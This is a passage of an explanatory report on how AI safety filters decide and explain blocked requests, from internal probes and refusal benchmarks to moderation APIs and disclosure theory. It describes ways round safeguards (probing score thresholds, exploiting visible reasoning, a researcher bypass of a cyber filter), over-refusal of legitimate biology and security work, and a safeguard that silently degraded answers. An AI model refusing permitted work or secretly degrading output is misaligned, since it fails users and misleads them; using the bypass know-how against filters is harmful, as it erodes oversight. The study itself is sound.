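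The final 2026 design makes it harder still to name one reason. Its first stage is a linear probe, a small program that reads the numbers Claude computes internally while it processes text. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. It averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger it, which also means that there may be no single word to blame. The probe passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a second filter, a separate language model. For these cases the system combines the two scores:

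final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × second filter's score

Suppose positive scores point to harm, negative scores point away from it, and the system blocks any request that scores above 0. If the probe gives 2 and the second filter gives −1, the final score is 1.10 − 0.45 = 0.65, so the system blocks a request that the second filter alone would have allowed. A reason taken from the second filter would be wrong here, and the only explanation available from the probe is a long list of weights.

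Cunningham and colleagues trained their probes and ordinary filters to apply the same written rules. But on a collection of attempted attacks, two ordinary filters' scores agreed more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with an ordinary filter's. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests. These differences show that the written rules left room for more than one way of deciding, but they don't prove that either program learned the wrong thing, because two imperfect guides to the same concept can also disagree.

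Anthropic describes the patterns the probe picks up as something like "this seems harmful". The probe's accuracy can't confirm that description. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that linear probes often achieve high accuracy while relying heavily on features that only tend to occur alongside the concept. For example, a probe for weapon requests might partly be detecting technical chemistry.

Other companies' filters follow written rules unevenly too. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested a range of filters against online platforms' official safety policies and found that the filters' performance varied widely between types of risk and between individual rules. The filters missed harmful content more often than they blocked harmless content, so a user who gets a request past one can't conclude that the rules allow it.

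### Harmless requests that models refuse

Developers also train chatbots to refuse some requests themselves, without a separate filter. Researchers test whether these refusals depend on meaning by using harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill the lights in a room. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes two well-known tests of this kind. XSTest, which has 250 safe requests in ten categories, showed that models refused harmless requests that looked like unsafe ones. In OR-Bench, which used 80,000 requests and 32 models, the models with stronger safety training tended to refuse more harmless requests.

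Recent models do much better. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on prompts from public tests and found that the older over-refusal tests leave little room for improvement. A few years ago, "blocked because you used the word 'kill'" would have accurately explained some refusals, but it would seldom be true of these models.

Specialist subjects are still difficult for safety filters. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three requests about designing proteins, with each set describing the same task for three different targets. In one set, the task is to design a protein that sticks tightly to a human protein, a protein from the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, or a bacterial toxin on the US government's list of dangerous agents. The researchers labelled these requests benign, borderline and dual-use (usable for good or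 harm), respectively.

Nineteen models received identical requests in May 2026, and their refusal rates ranged from under 1 per cent to about 95 per cent, so they can't all have been applying the same concept of a dangerous request. A low refusal rate wasn't a sign of good judgement either. On 15 further requests that any careful model should refuse, eight models refused at least 95 per cent of the time, but three refused only about 1 per cent of the time.

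To see whether refusals followed the risk, Weidener and colleagues used a measure called Youden's J:

J = share of dual-use requests refused − share of benign requests refused

A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or refuses nothing. Grok 4.20, made by xAI, scored highest at 0.787, although six models refused more often overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 per cent lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting dual-use requests.

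A score of 0.787 suggests that a model can separate requests by a distinction a biologist would recognise, but a model could also score well by reacting to names, because only the target changes within each set. The toxin request described above contains the words "toxin" and "select agent", the official term for a listed danger. To rule this out, the researchers would need requests that mention dangerous targets for obviously safe purposes, and requests for dangerous help that name nothing alarming.

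### Harmfulness and refusal inside a model

A model can refuse a harmless request even when its internal numbers indicate that it is harmless. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports this in three openly available chat models, two versions of Meta's Llama and one of Alibaba's Qwen. All three are small by current standards, with 7 or 8 billion weights.

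The researchers recorded the models' internal numbers at the last token of the user's request and again after the markers that close the user's turn, just before the answer begins. At each point, they averaged the numbers separately for harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which average each of the model's mistakes was closer to.

At the first point, harmless requests that the model went on to refuse were mostly closer to the other harmless requests, but at the second they were closer to the refused ones. Harmful requests that the model wrongly answered showed the reverse pattern. The numbers at the first point therefore seem mainly to reflect whether a request is harmful, and those at the second whether the model will refuse it.

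Zhao and colleagues also changed the numbers, because their similarity doesn't prove that a model uses them. They subtracted the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones and called the resulting list of differences the harmfulness direction. They made a refusal direction in the same way from refused and accepted requests. Adding either direction to the numbers for harmless requests made the models refuse more often. On Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals up to 94 per cent of the time and the refusal direction up to 100 per cent. The harmfulness direction had much less effect on the other two models.

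This left open whether the two directions represented the same thing. To test this, the researchers showed the model a harmless request and asked whether it could cause harm. The possible answers were "Certainly" and "No", which was correct. Adding the harmfulness direction pushed the model towards "Certainly", as if the request were harmful, while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

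The opposite effects are good evidence that the directions differ. They are weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's assessment of harm. "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal, so a push towards refusing could hide a change in that assessment.

The harmfulness directions also differed more between types of risk than the refusal directions did. If that holds for larger models, the refusal signal may contain little information about what was wrong with the request. A company that wanted to tell a user "blocked: weapons" would do better to look at the earlier harmfulness signal, but would then need to check that this signal had led to the refusal.

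Zhao and colleagues turned the earlier signal into a filter and tested it on harmless requests that the models had refused. It correctly classed 78.5 to 100 per cent of them as harmless, depending on the model. Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained as a safety filter, correctly classed 50 to 84.4 per cent. So the models contained usable information about harmfulness, a concept people recognise, but their refusals didn't always match it. Text that means nothing to a reader can also change whether a model refuses.

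### Whether a stated reason is the real one

The simplest reason a filter can give is a category. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a filter that returns a verdict, the main rule category that the request falls under and a confidence in that category. An operator can use these to automatically block a clear case of computer crime and have a person review a doubtful request for professional advice. But the category is also a prediction by the model. The confidence comes from the probability the model assigned to the category name, and nothing checks whether the features of the request that led to the category also led to the verdict.

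Weidener and colleagues report that 99.8 per cent of the refusals by Anthropic's models were labelled "safety policy". The researchers assigned that label automatically whenever a provider's filter blocked a response, so we can learn almost nothing from the figure about what triggered the filter.

Some newer filters write out a rationale before giving a verdict. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) found that the rationale and the verdict don't always agree. A filter may describe a request as harmful and then label it safe, or describe it as harmless and then block it. In the second case, a user shown the rationale would read an argument for allowing the request.

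To measure the problem, Wang and colleagues scored each rationale on whether it applied the written rules correctly and whether the verdict followed from it. They combined the two scores like this:

consistency = λ × rules score + (1 − λ) × verdict score

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each part counts. Training a model with about 7 billion weights to make its rationales and verdicts agree raised its average consistency score on user requests from 8.02 to 9.39, apparently out of 10. Its F1 score, which falls when a filter misses harmful requests or blocks harmless ones, rose from 69.9 to 81.6 per cent.

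Better consistency didn't always bring better verdicts. In another comparison, a rival training method scored higher on consistency than the researchers' own method (9.65 against 9.36) but slightly lower on F1 (80.7 per cent against 81.6). A filter's reasoning can be consistent and still lead to the wrong verdict if it starts from a misreading of the request.

Consistency also does not make a rationale faithful. To create training rationales, Wang and colleagues gave a language model each request with the correct verdict and had it write a justification. They kept the justifications that fitted both the rules and the verdict. The filter trained on these may have learned to reason its way to a verdict, or only to write a convincing justification for a verdict it would have given anyway. Finding out which requires changing the rationale and checking whether the verdict changes too.

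Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) ran a similar test in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, using four openly available models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Each model produced five separate pieces of reasoning for each of 1,946 requests, and then five answers from each piece. The researchers scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

In all four models, the scores for answers to the same request varied substantially less when the reasoning was fixed. If a model had settled on its answer before it began to reason, fixing the reasoning would have changed nothing. But if its answers always scored 0 after one piece of reasoning and 1 after another, the scores would vary widely overall and not at all once the reasoning was fixed, because the reasoning made the difference. For GPT-OSS-20B, a model from OpenAI, the average standard deviation fell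 to 0.003, so the reasoning almost completely determined whether it refused.

This is evidence in favour of stated reasons, since the text did affect the outcome. But the part that mattered wasn't always one that a reader would pick out. Yamaguchi and colleagues looked more closely at 32 requests per model for which the reasoning had made an unusually large difference. In a small model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often determined the outcome. For one request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 attempts each. Anyone reading the full reasoning would probably have attributed the result to the argument that followed rather than to the wording of the first sentence.

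GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning was closer to what a reader would expect, with its decisions forming more gradually as it reasoned. OpenAI had trained it to reason about written safety rules, which may explain the difference, but the models also differ in other ways and the comparison covers only a few dozen requests.

These results concern a model that explains its own decision. When a separate filter blocks a request, a chatbot that tries to explain the block is explaining another system's decision, as GPT-4o was when it described face matches made by other software. Unless the company gives the chatbot information from the filter, it can only guess why the request was blocked.

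### The hidden list in Stable Diffusion's filter

Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, came with a filter for explicit pictures. The filter turned each new picture into a list of numbers and compared that list with stored lists, each of which stood for a forbidden concept. The developers released the stored lists without the words they represented.

Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out that the filter aimed to block sexual content but ignored violence, gore and other disturbing material. They describe the filter as obfuscated and poorly documented, which made it hard for people building on Stable Diffusion to prevent misuse of their products.

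For example, someone making a picture app for schools could have wrongly assumed that the program's safety filter would stop gory images, and she couldn't have discovered her mistake from the numbers. A user whose holiday picture disappeared couldn't have found out that the filter was meant to catch sexual content, so he wouldn't have known whether to change the swimwear or the setting. Unlike Anthropic's probe, this filter began with concepts that people could name, so the developers could have explained it just by publishing the words.

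The secrecy offered little protection. People who wanted violent pictures didn't have to evade a filter that didn't check for violence, and they could discover this by requesting such a picture. The secrecy mainly hid this gap from developers who trusted the filter and might otherwise have added their own check. The case for secrecy is a little stronger for sexual content, because the exact words would have shown which kinds of image the filter checked for. But the filter was part of an openly available program, and Rando and colleagues worked out its purpose without the developers' help. They argue that developers should fully document the safety measures in future releases so that outsiders can help improve them.

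Some recent filters are much better documented. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a filter for text and images and sets out its default rules as 8 broad areas, 27 categories and more than 80 specific types of risk, from sexual content to cybersecurity and animal abuse. A developer can check this list for the material she is worried about, which she couldn't do with Stable Diffusion's numbers. Operators can also replace the default rules with their own.

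She would still have to test the filter, because the list describes what its makers wanted it to catch. The categories missing from the list may be a more reliable guide to how the filter behaves. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) reports that developers still train most filters of this kind on a fixed set of harmful categories. One of them, LlavaGuard, was trained on several versions of the rules but still couldn't recognise types of harm outside its set. Anyone who reads the published categories of such a filter can tell what it will probably let through, including developers who need to know which checks to add.

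## What AI services tell users when a request is blocked

Most people use AI models through a third-party product, such as a shop's help chat or a tutoring app. The product's developer sends each message to a company such as OpenAI or Google, gets back the result of any safety check, and decides what to show the user. The developer often receives a much fuller explanation than the user does.

### What developers receive

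OpenAI runs a free moderation service that developers can use to filter content in their own products. For each message, the service returns an overall flag, plus a yes or no and a score from 0 to 1 for each of 13 kinds of content, such as harassment or advice on breaking the law. The service doesn't block anything itself, and OpenAI advises developers against blocking automatically based on the scores. OpenAI also warns that even a refusal can be flagged if it discusses harmful content.

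OpenAI's moderation service doesn't return the score at which it flags content. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one developer asked for this number because people who set their own limits have to guess it. Leaving it out conceals little, because if the limit for a category is fixed, anyone who collects enough results can narrow it down to between the highest score that passed and the lowest that was flagged.

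A product that shows its users only "message blocked" doesn't fully hide the moderation scores behind that decision. An attacker who knows that the product relies on OpenAI's moderation service could get scores from the service directly, though he would still have to find out what score threshold the product uses. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) mentions a rate limit, which would slow him down.

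Google gives more detail about blocked requests in some products than in others. Developers who use its Gemini models through the Gemini API, the connection for outside software, get an error code and a short message when a filter blocks something. The sample message in Google's *Safety settings* is "Request blocked due to safety violations (harmful content). Please modify your input and retry." An honest user learns that she should change something, but not what. Jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round the safety measures, have a separate code. As with a face login that reports its checks separately, this could show an attacker which of his problems he has solved. In AI Studio, where developers try out the models, they can point at the words "Content blocked" to see the category and the probability of harm.

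Google's *Safety and content filters* covers the same models on Google Cloud, where developers can get much more detail. If a filter blocks an answer, Google can return two scores for each of four categories: how likely the content is to be harmful, and how severe the harm would be. In one sample, the filter blocked an answer as dangerous content with a probability score of 0.954 and a severity score of 0.434. Google states that it rounds both scores to one decimal place, but its sample responses show many more. If real responses do the same, nearly any change to a text would show up in the score. Rounding slowed Adler's attack on face matchers but didn't stop it, and unrounded scores wouldn't slow such an attack.

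These scores are easy to misread. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although the second describes something worse. Many developers may never see the scores, because Google turns the adjustable filters off by default for recent models and returns no scores when they are off. Developers can still get scores for Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, according to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*.

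If Google Cloud rejects the request itself, the developer gets only a code. One code means prohibited content, another means that the reason is unspecified, and a third covers everything else. In describing the third code, Google adds that it doesn't support every language, so a person writing in an unsupported language might think they are being accused of breaking the rules.

Microsoft's filters on Azure, its cloud service, return a severity level, which is in effect a score rounded to one of four values. *Guardrail annotations (classic)*, which covers an older version of the developer site, lists the levels as safe, low, medium and high for each of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. For an attempted jailbreak, the developer learns only whether the system detected one and whether it blocked it.

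Azure's check for copied code gives a far more specific explanation. It can return the URL of a public repository containing the same code, along with its licence. Developers need this information to comply with the licence. Because it is already public, disclosing it tells attackers almost nothing about how to evade the check.

According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a refusal comes with a category and a sentence of explanation, but no scores. In one example, the category is "cyber" and the explanation is "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm," which adds nothing to the category. The other categories are biology, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and general harms. Anthropic warns that harmless work can also trigger most of them, and it leaves both fields empty if the refusal fits no category.

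| Service | What the developer receives | What the person typing sees |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | A flag, plus a label and a score for each of 13 kinds of content | Whatever the developer chooses to show |
| Gemini API | An error code and a short message | Whatever the developer chooses to show |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | A reason code for a blocked request, or probability and severity scores for a blocked answer | Whatever the developer chooses to show |
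| Azure filters | A category, one of four severity levels, and whether the filter acted | Whatever the developer chooses to show |
| Claude API | Usually a category and a sentence, and the name of the model that answered | Whatever the developer chooses to show |
| Claude's own apps | Not applicable | A notice that the model has switched, and the name of the model that answered |
| OpenAI's extra cybersecurity and biology checks | A notice about the checks | A notice, often with an offer to retry on a less capable model |

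Services give the most detailed scores for everyday problems such as hate and violence, where a developer may reasonably want a different limit for a war game than for a school. OpenAI and Anthropic describe no scores for their filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons. This is consistent with the evidence from face recognition, where the score helped attackers most, but neither company gives that as the reason.

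### Being passed to a weaker model

In 2026 the larger developers began answering many suspicious requests with a less capable model instead of refusing them. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June with filters for cybersecurity, biology and some AI research. When a filter blocks a request, a less capable Claude model usually answers it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the user sees a notice of the switch and a label with the name of the model that answered. If the user turns off automatic switching, the conversation pauses when a request is blocked, and the user can edit the message.

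A user whose request is blocked may not know what to edit. Anthropic's filters check everything the model reads, including web pages, files and the model's memory of earlier conversations, so they can block a request because of something the user didn't type. The company doesn't describe a notice that would identify the source. A notice such as "The problem is in the second attachment" could keep an honest user from rewording the wrong text, but an attacker who had spread a request over several attachments would also learn which one to rewrite.

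OpenAI's notices have become less specific. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how the company's filters sent suspicious requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the weaker GPT-5.2 instead. Users of some models and apps saw a message about "possible cybersecurity risk" or "possible biological safety risk", which OpenAI lists as older wordings. The newer message names neither subject. It mentions "additional safety checks" that may take extra time and offers a faster model that may handle complex requests less well. Whether the message appears depends on the request and on recent account activity, so a user can't tell which of the two triggered it.

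A visible switch shows an attacker that his disguise failed. If the company said nothing and let the model answer badly, he might waste days on the results. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with a safeguard of this kind against suspected distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic could degrade or alter the answers without telling the user.

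AI researchers objected that the hidden safeguard could distort their tests of the model and leave them unsure whether they had broken a rule. Someone who gets a poor answer and no notice can't appeal or ask another model, and may mislead others by publishing the result. Within days of the launch, Anthropic said it would make the safeguard visible. It now promises on its help pages to notify users of every switch, so even a company worried about copying decided to tell users at least that a switch had happened.

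Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests, with the stated aim of disrupting large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards. The charge applies when Anthropic blocks a request before producing any answer and the request concerns biology, building rival AI models or extracting the model's reasoning. As of September 2026, these were the categories in which Anthropic measured few wrong blocks. An attacker who needs 10,000 queries pays for all of them, far more than a biologist blocked once by mistake, but the biologist still pays for a refusal and gets a one-word category as the explanation.

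### Hidden and visible reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. When a model reasons about whether to refuse a request, this text may show which rule it applied and what nearly led it to decide differently. If the text accurately reflects how the model decided, it explains much more than a category label does.

When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the model's reasoning from users and showed them a summary written by the model. *Learning to reason with LLMs* gave the reasons as user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning for signs of trouble, such as the model manipulating its user. These reasons didn't include keeping attackers from learning how the model decides to refuse. Monitoring works best if the model reasons freely, so OpenAI didn't want to train the reasoning to follow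 its content rules, and it didn't want users to read reasoning without that training. It admitted that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with its reasoning visible to users. In its developer documentation, DeepSeek offered the reasoning text for people to view, display and use for distillation. It presented the release as a contribution to open research. DeepSeek also published the model's weights, which let anyone running R1 on their own computer read the reasoning, so hiding it on DeepSeek's website would have protected very little.

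Anthropic made the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet visible to users in February 2025. *Claude's extended thinking*, the company's post about the change, said this helped people trust and check the answers, but warned that attackers might use the visible reasoning to find better ways around the model's safeguards. Developers who want to see how Claude reasoned now get a summary. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a filter blocks prompts that ask the model to repeat its reasoning word for word, and doesn't pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic classes these prompts as distillation attempts, so the filter also protects the company from competitors. Users can still ask "why did you do that?"

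Some evidence supports the worry that explanations help attackers. A 2025 study reported that refusals fell from 98 per cent to under 2 per cent when attackers exploited displayed safety reasoning. The 98 per cent is the refusal rate without an attack, so the drop doesn't show how much of the attack's success came from displaying the reasoning. Newer models have replaced those in the study, and nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for them.

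A summary gives honest users some of the explanation, but it may leave out the detail that decided the outcome. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the wording of a single opening sentence could determine whether a small model refused, and a summary would probably drop a detail like that. A chemistry student who read "I considered whether this could help someone make a weapon" would still know what the concern was.

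### Public rules about refusing

Developers are more open about their general rules than about individual decisions. OpenAI first published its Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave, in 2024. In the versions published since 2025, OpenAI calls for short, neutral refusals. The model shouldn't accuse the user or guess at motives, and it doesn't have to explain at length, although OpenAI accepts that mentioning the relevant rule can sometimes help.

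In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to tell people what it won't help with, even if it doesn't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. Anthropic also asks Claude not to give a deliberately worse answer while implying that it is doing its best. This document is separate from the lists of rules Anthropic uses to train its filters, which it also calls constitutions.

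Under both documents, the model should tell users when it won't help with a request, but it can decide whether to explain why. The hidden safeguard at the launch of Fable 5 didn't meet even that standard, because it degraded answers without telling users. Anthropic could argue that the constitution governs how Claude behaves and not what the company does to Claude's answers, but a user who received a degraded answer couldn't have known which of the two was responsible.

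Public rules can give users some of the information that a vague notice leaves out. Anthropic lists virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design as subjects that Fable 5 often passes to a weaker model, so a toxicologist who gets a notice can make a good guess at why. An attacker can read the same list, but presumably already knew that a question about toxins would attract attention.

### What unexplained blocks cost honest users

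In *"As an AI language model, I cannot"*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) compared brief refusals that gave no reason with refusals that gave facts, expressed an opinion or steered the user towards something else. Participants found the brief refusals more frustrating, less useful and less appropriate. They generally liked the ones that steered them towards something else.

Giving part of an answer may matter more than giving a reason. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people judge different responses to requests. Answers with general information but no practical details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. This is an argument for passing a blocked request to a weaker model, which can at least tell the user something. But both studies measured what people thought of a refusal, not how often a reason enables an honest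 person to fix a request. That benefit has to be weighed against the help a reason gives an attacker.

Security engineers have some of the clearest complaints, because defending a system involves many of the same steps as attacking it. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) lists ordinary tasks that set off OpenAI's cybersecurity warning in Codex, its coding tool, including reviewing how a program stores its passwords and keys, assessing a known flaw in third-party software, and writing a program that feeds odd inputs to another program to find bugs. The warnings slowed the tool down and sometimes stopped the work. An earlier post, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), mentions dozens of reports on the tool's public issue tracker of work being wrongly flagged.

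Vaughan's posts are from a personal blog, but OpenAI also acknowledges in its API guidance that its safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate security research or defensive work, and that it may temporarily limit access while it reviews the activity. OpenAI expects this to affect only a small portion of traffic, but that could still be a large share of the traffic from security engineers, who are most likely to need the model for such work.

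Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless because they are close to dangerous ones. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls these requests a "safety margin" and says it was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Amazon researchers then found a way round the cybersecurity filter and got the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic trained a new filter that stopped their technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

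Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries when it launched the model, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. In August, about two months after the launch, Anthropic retrained the filter with more detailed exceptions, and the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model fell by about 85 per cent in its tests. People can now ask about lab results or symptoms with far fewer interruptions. But Anthropic still considers the model unusable for professional biology research and drug development, because the filter still diverts questions about subjects such as virology and toxicology to the weaker model.

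Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Fable 5 silently switched to a weaker model at the start of nearly every session in Anthropic's coding tool, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. In one session he had typed only "hello!" The report is secondhand and the site is not an established news outlet, so the case needs confirmation. If it is accurate, no rewording could have helped him, because he would have needed to know what the filter had reacted to.

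The same thing happens with older filters for everyday harms. In May 2026, after Azure blocked requests that seemed safe, a developer named Rota asked on Microsoft's support forum which filter settings would suit a public-health information service. A health service has to discuss self-harm and sexual health, so its developer could not tell from the category label alone whether the filter had made a mistake or had caught a subject it was built to block.

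For a request in Anthropic's safety margin, a faithful explanation would be roughly "this is probably harmless, but it is too close to a subject we block". That would save an honest user from looking for a mistake in her request. It might also be less risky than it seems, because an attacker who uses the explanation to get just past the filter has reached only the margin, where the answers are unlikely to be dangerous. The risk is that he then tries the same disguise on a worse request. It could work there if it is what Anthropic calls a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, rather than a narrow one.

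### Verified access

A company can find out who is asking and relax the filter for people it trusts, instead of explaining the filter to everyone. OpenAI set up Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for security professionals, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, when it warned that its monitors might affect people doing security work. Approved users can do more of this work, including, at the higher levels, analysing malicious software and testing whether a flaw can be exploited.

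OpenAI still refuses some requests from approved users, and it doesn't allow them to pass their access on to customers or work on systems they neither own nor have permission to test. Stolen accounts are a weakness of any such scheme, and OpenAI requires individual members of one tier to protect theirs with a physical security key. Users who no longer qualify get a notice that lets them find out which requirement they failed. OpenAI can be specific here because telling users that their account needs a security key doesn't show them how to disguise a request.

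Anthropic has separate programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. The life sciences programme gives verified organisations access to Anthropic's most capable models for internal research, with filters that allow more biology. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a model that only vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists can use. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic launched in September, wasn't yet available in the cybersecurity programme, but organisations already in it could use Opus 5 with fewer restrictions.

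Verification helps a professional more than an explanation would, because the filter stops interrupting her work. It also doesn't help an attacker who can't pass the checks. But it does little for a student, a hobbyist who finds a flaw in a router, or a small charity with nobody to fill in the forms, who all still get the one-word label. Neither company describes giving verified users fuller reasons when their requests are still refused, although verified users are probably the safest people to give those reasons to.

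### Reporting a wrong block

Users without verified access can report a mistaken block. Anthropic asks for feedback if a block seems unrelated to the subjects it lists or keeps interrupting legitimate work, and it uses the reports to make its filters more precise. It doesn't promise to review the individual request or tell the person what went wrong. Developers whose prompts keep triggering the filter against extracting reasoning can also contact support and quote the number of the blocked request.

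A real appeal would need someone at the company to look at the request, the score and the passage that triggered the filter. The reviewer could see the full explanation and correct the mistake, while the user would learn only that the request could now go through. An attacker could appeal too, but a person would read each attempt, which makes appeals a poor way to test disguised requests. Human review would be expensive, since at the rate in Anthropic's month-long trial, its filter would flag 500 of every million requests. It could also be too slow for a security engineer in the middle of a job, who can't wait a day for each answer.

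## Models of when disclosure costs more than it gives

Telling people why an AI system blocked them helps some honest users and some attackers, so a company needs a way to weigh the benefit against the harm. Cryptographers, lawyers and economists have worked on this problem, mostly without face logins or chatbots in mind. They disagree largely because they make different assumptions about what attackers could learn without an explanation.

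### Kerckhoffs's principle

In the 19th century the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, the string of characters used to encrypt and decrypt messages. Cryptographers still widely accept this and distrust "security through obscurity", which depends on hiding how a system works.

The principle is difficult to apply to a bank's face matcher because it is hard to say what the key would be. With a suitable key, the bank could explain the rest of the system to everyone without making it less secure, as long as it kept the key secret. A good key is random and easy to replace, and nobody can work it out by watching the cipher in use. The model's weights don't meet this standard, because attackers can gradually infer them from its ordinary answers. Replacing the weights may not help much either,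 since attacks developed on one face model often work on another. The customer's face is even less suitable as a key, because she shows it to everyone she meets and can't change it.

The closest equivalent is probably a filter that chooses randomly between several models for each request, so even someone who knew the whole design couldn't predict the verdict. But an attacker could resubmit the same request until it got through, and an honest user might get different verdicts on the same question.

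Without the key, someone attacking a good cipher can do little better than guess, but a classifier makes mistakes whether or not anyone knows about them, and hiding the model only makes them slower to find. Kerckhoffs's principle is still good advice for testing a system, which should hold up against people who know how it works. But it doesn't show that explanations are harmless when the system has unfixed flaws.

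In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) come close to applying the principle to classifiers. They call secrecy "not a robust solution" because information can leak and outsiders can learn from the classifier's decisions. But they accept that some classifiers may need secrecy to work well.

### Swire's account of when disclosure helps

In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, the law professor Peter Swire (2004) tried to work out when secrecy is justified. He contrasted the computer experts' slogan that there is no security through obscurity with the military one that loose lips sink ships, and argued that each makes sense in its own setting. People who publish software expect outsiders to find and help fix its flaws, and they expect attackers to discover the details anyway. A navy that publishes its sailing times gets no such help, and the enemy may have had no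 other way to learn them.

Swire's model ranks the relevant factors as high or low instead of assigning them numbers, according to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure*. One factor is how much an attacker learns from each attack. If he learns a lot, secrecy won't last long. By this reasoning, secrecy protects a phone that gives an impostor five tries much better than it protects a filter that lets a program send thousands of requests and read the scores.

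The benefit to defenders is less clear for explanations of single decisions. A programmer who finds a flaw in published software can fix it, but a chemistry student who learns why a filter blocked her question can only rephrase the question. The filter improves only if she reports the mistake and the company acts on it. Most of the benefit of explaining a block therefore goes to the user and isn't counted when only security is measured.

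David Byrden, in a message that Farber (2004) forwarded as *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, objected to Swire's treatment of disclosure as all or nothing, since supporters of disclosure don't want to publish every detail. Aitel, who worked at the security company Immunity, rejected Swire's conclusion that there is no necessary difference between computer security and physical security. He argued that people notice a stolen chair but may not know that someone has hacked them. A bank will usually hear from a customer whose account has been emptied, but a chatbot company may never learn that its filter let a weapon recipe through, so it can't count on repairing a flaw after an explanation has exposed it.

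Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure, Redux* describes a later paper in which Swire separated the effect of disclosure on security from its effect on competition. A company can therefore have a reason to stay silent even when an explanation wouldn't help attackers. OpenAI, for example, gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding o1's reasoning.

### Strategic classification

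Hardt and colleagues treat disclosure as a game. Their opening example is a school that selects students by the number of books in their parents' home, a number highly correlated with success at school. Once parents know the rule, they can fill an attic with unread books.

The decision-maker moves first by publishing a rule, f. Each person then sees the rule and may change his real input, x, to a new one, x′, at a cost of c(x, x′). Finally the decision-maker applies the rule to the new input. If acceptance counts as 1 and refusal as −1, the person chooses x′ to make this as large as possible:

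f(x′) − c(x, x′)

A person gains 2 by going from refusal to acceptance, so they change their input only if the change costs them less than 2. The decision-maker wants as many decisions as possible to match the ones people deserved on their original inputs.

Suppose the school wants students from homes with more than 50 books, and each extra book costs a family 0.1. A family will buy up to 19 books to get a child in, because 20 would cost 2, which is all that admission is worth to them. If the school announces a minimum of 51, every family with at least 32 books will reach it. If it announces a minimum of 70, only families that already have more than 50 will reach it, so the school gets exactly the students it wanted even though everyone knows the rule.

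The main result generalises this example. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a rule that is as close as the decision-maker likes to the best possible one, even though people respond to it. The method needs labelled examples and a cost of the form

c(x, x′) = max(0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x))

This means the cost is a value for where the person ends up minus a value for where he started, or zero if the result is negative. Buying books fits this form. For costs in general, Hardt and colleagues proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a very widely held belief in computer science is wrong. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that, under a similar assumption, no efficient method can find even a rule that small changes can't improve.

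Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 tips from Apontador, a Brazilian review site, half of them spam. They treated some changes as easy for spammers, such as using more words, and others as hard, such as removing a web address that the spammer needs people to visit. Their method classified the tips more accurately than a standard classifier even when spammers changed their messages only a little and the researchers had misjudged how hard the changes were. However, the researchers calculated how spammers would respond and didn't observe real ones.

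The school's solution makes a deserving family with 55 books buy 15 useless ones to get a place. It works only because every family values a place equally. If one family would pay 10 times as much as the others, the school would have to raise the minimum so far that most deserving families gave up. Banks have this problem, because a thief may put far more effort into a login than a customer who wants to check her balance.

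### When secrecy hurts the decision-maker

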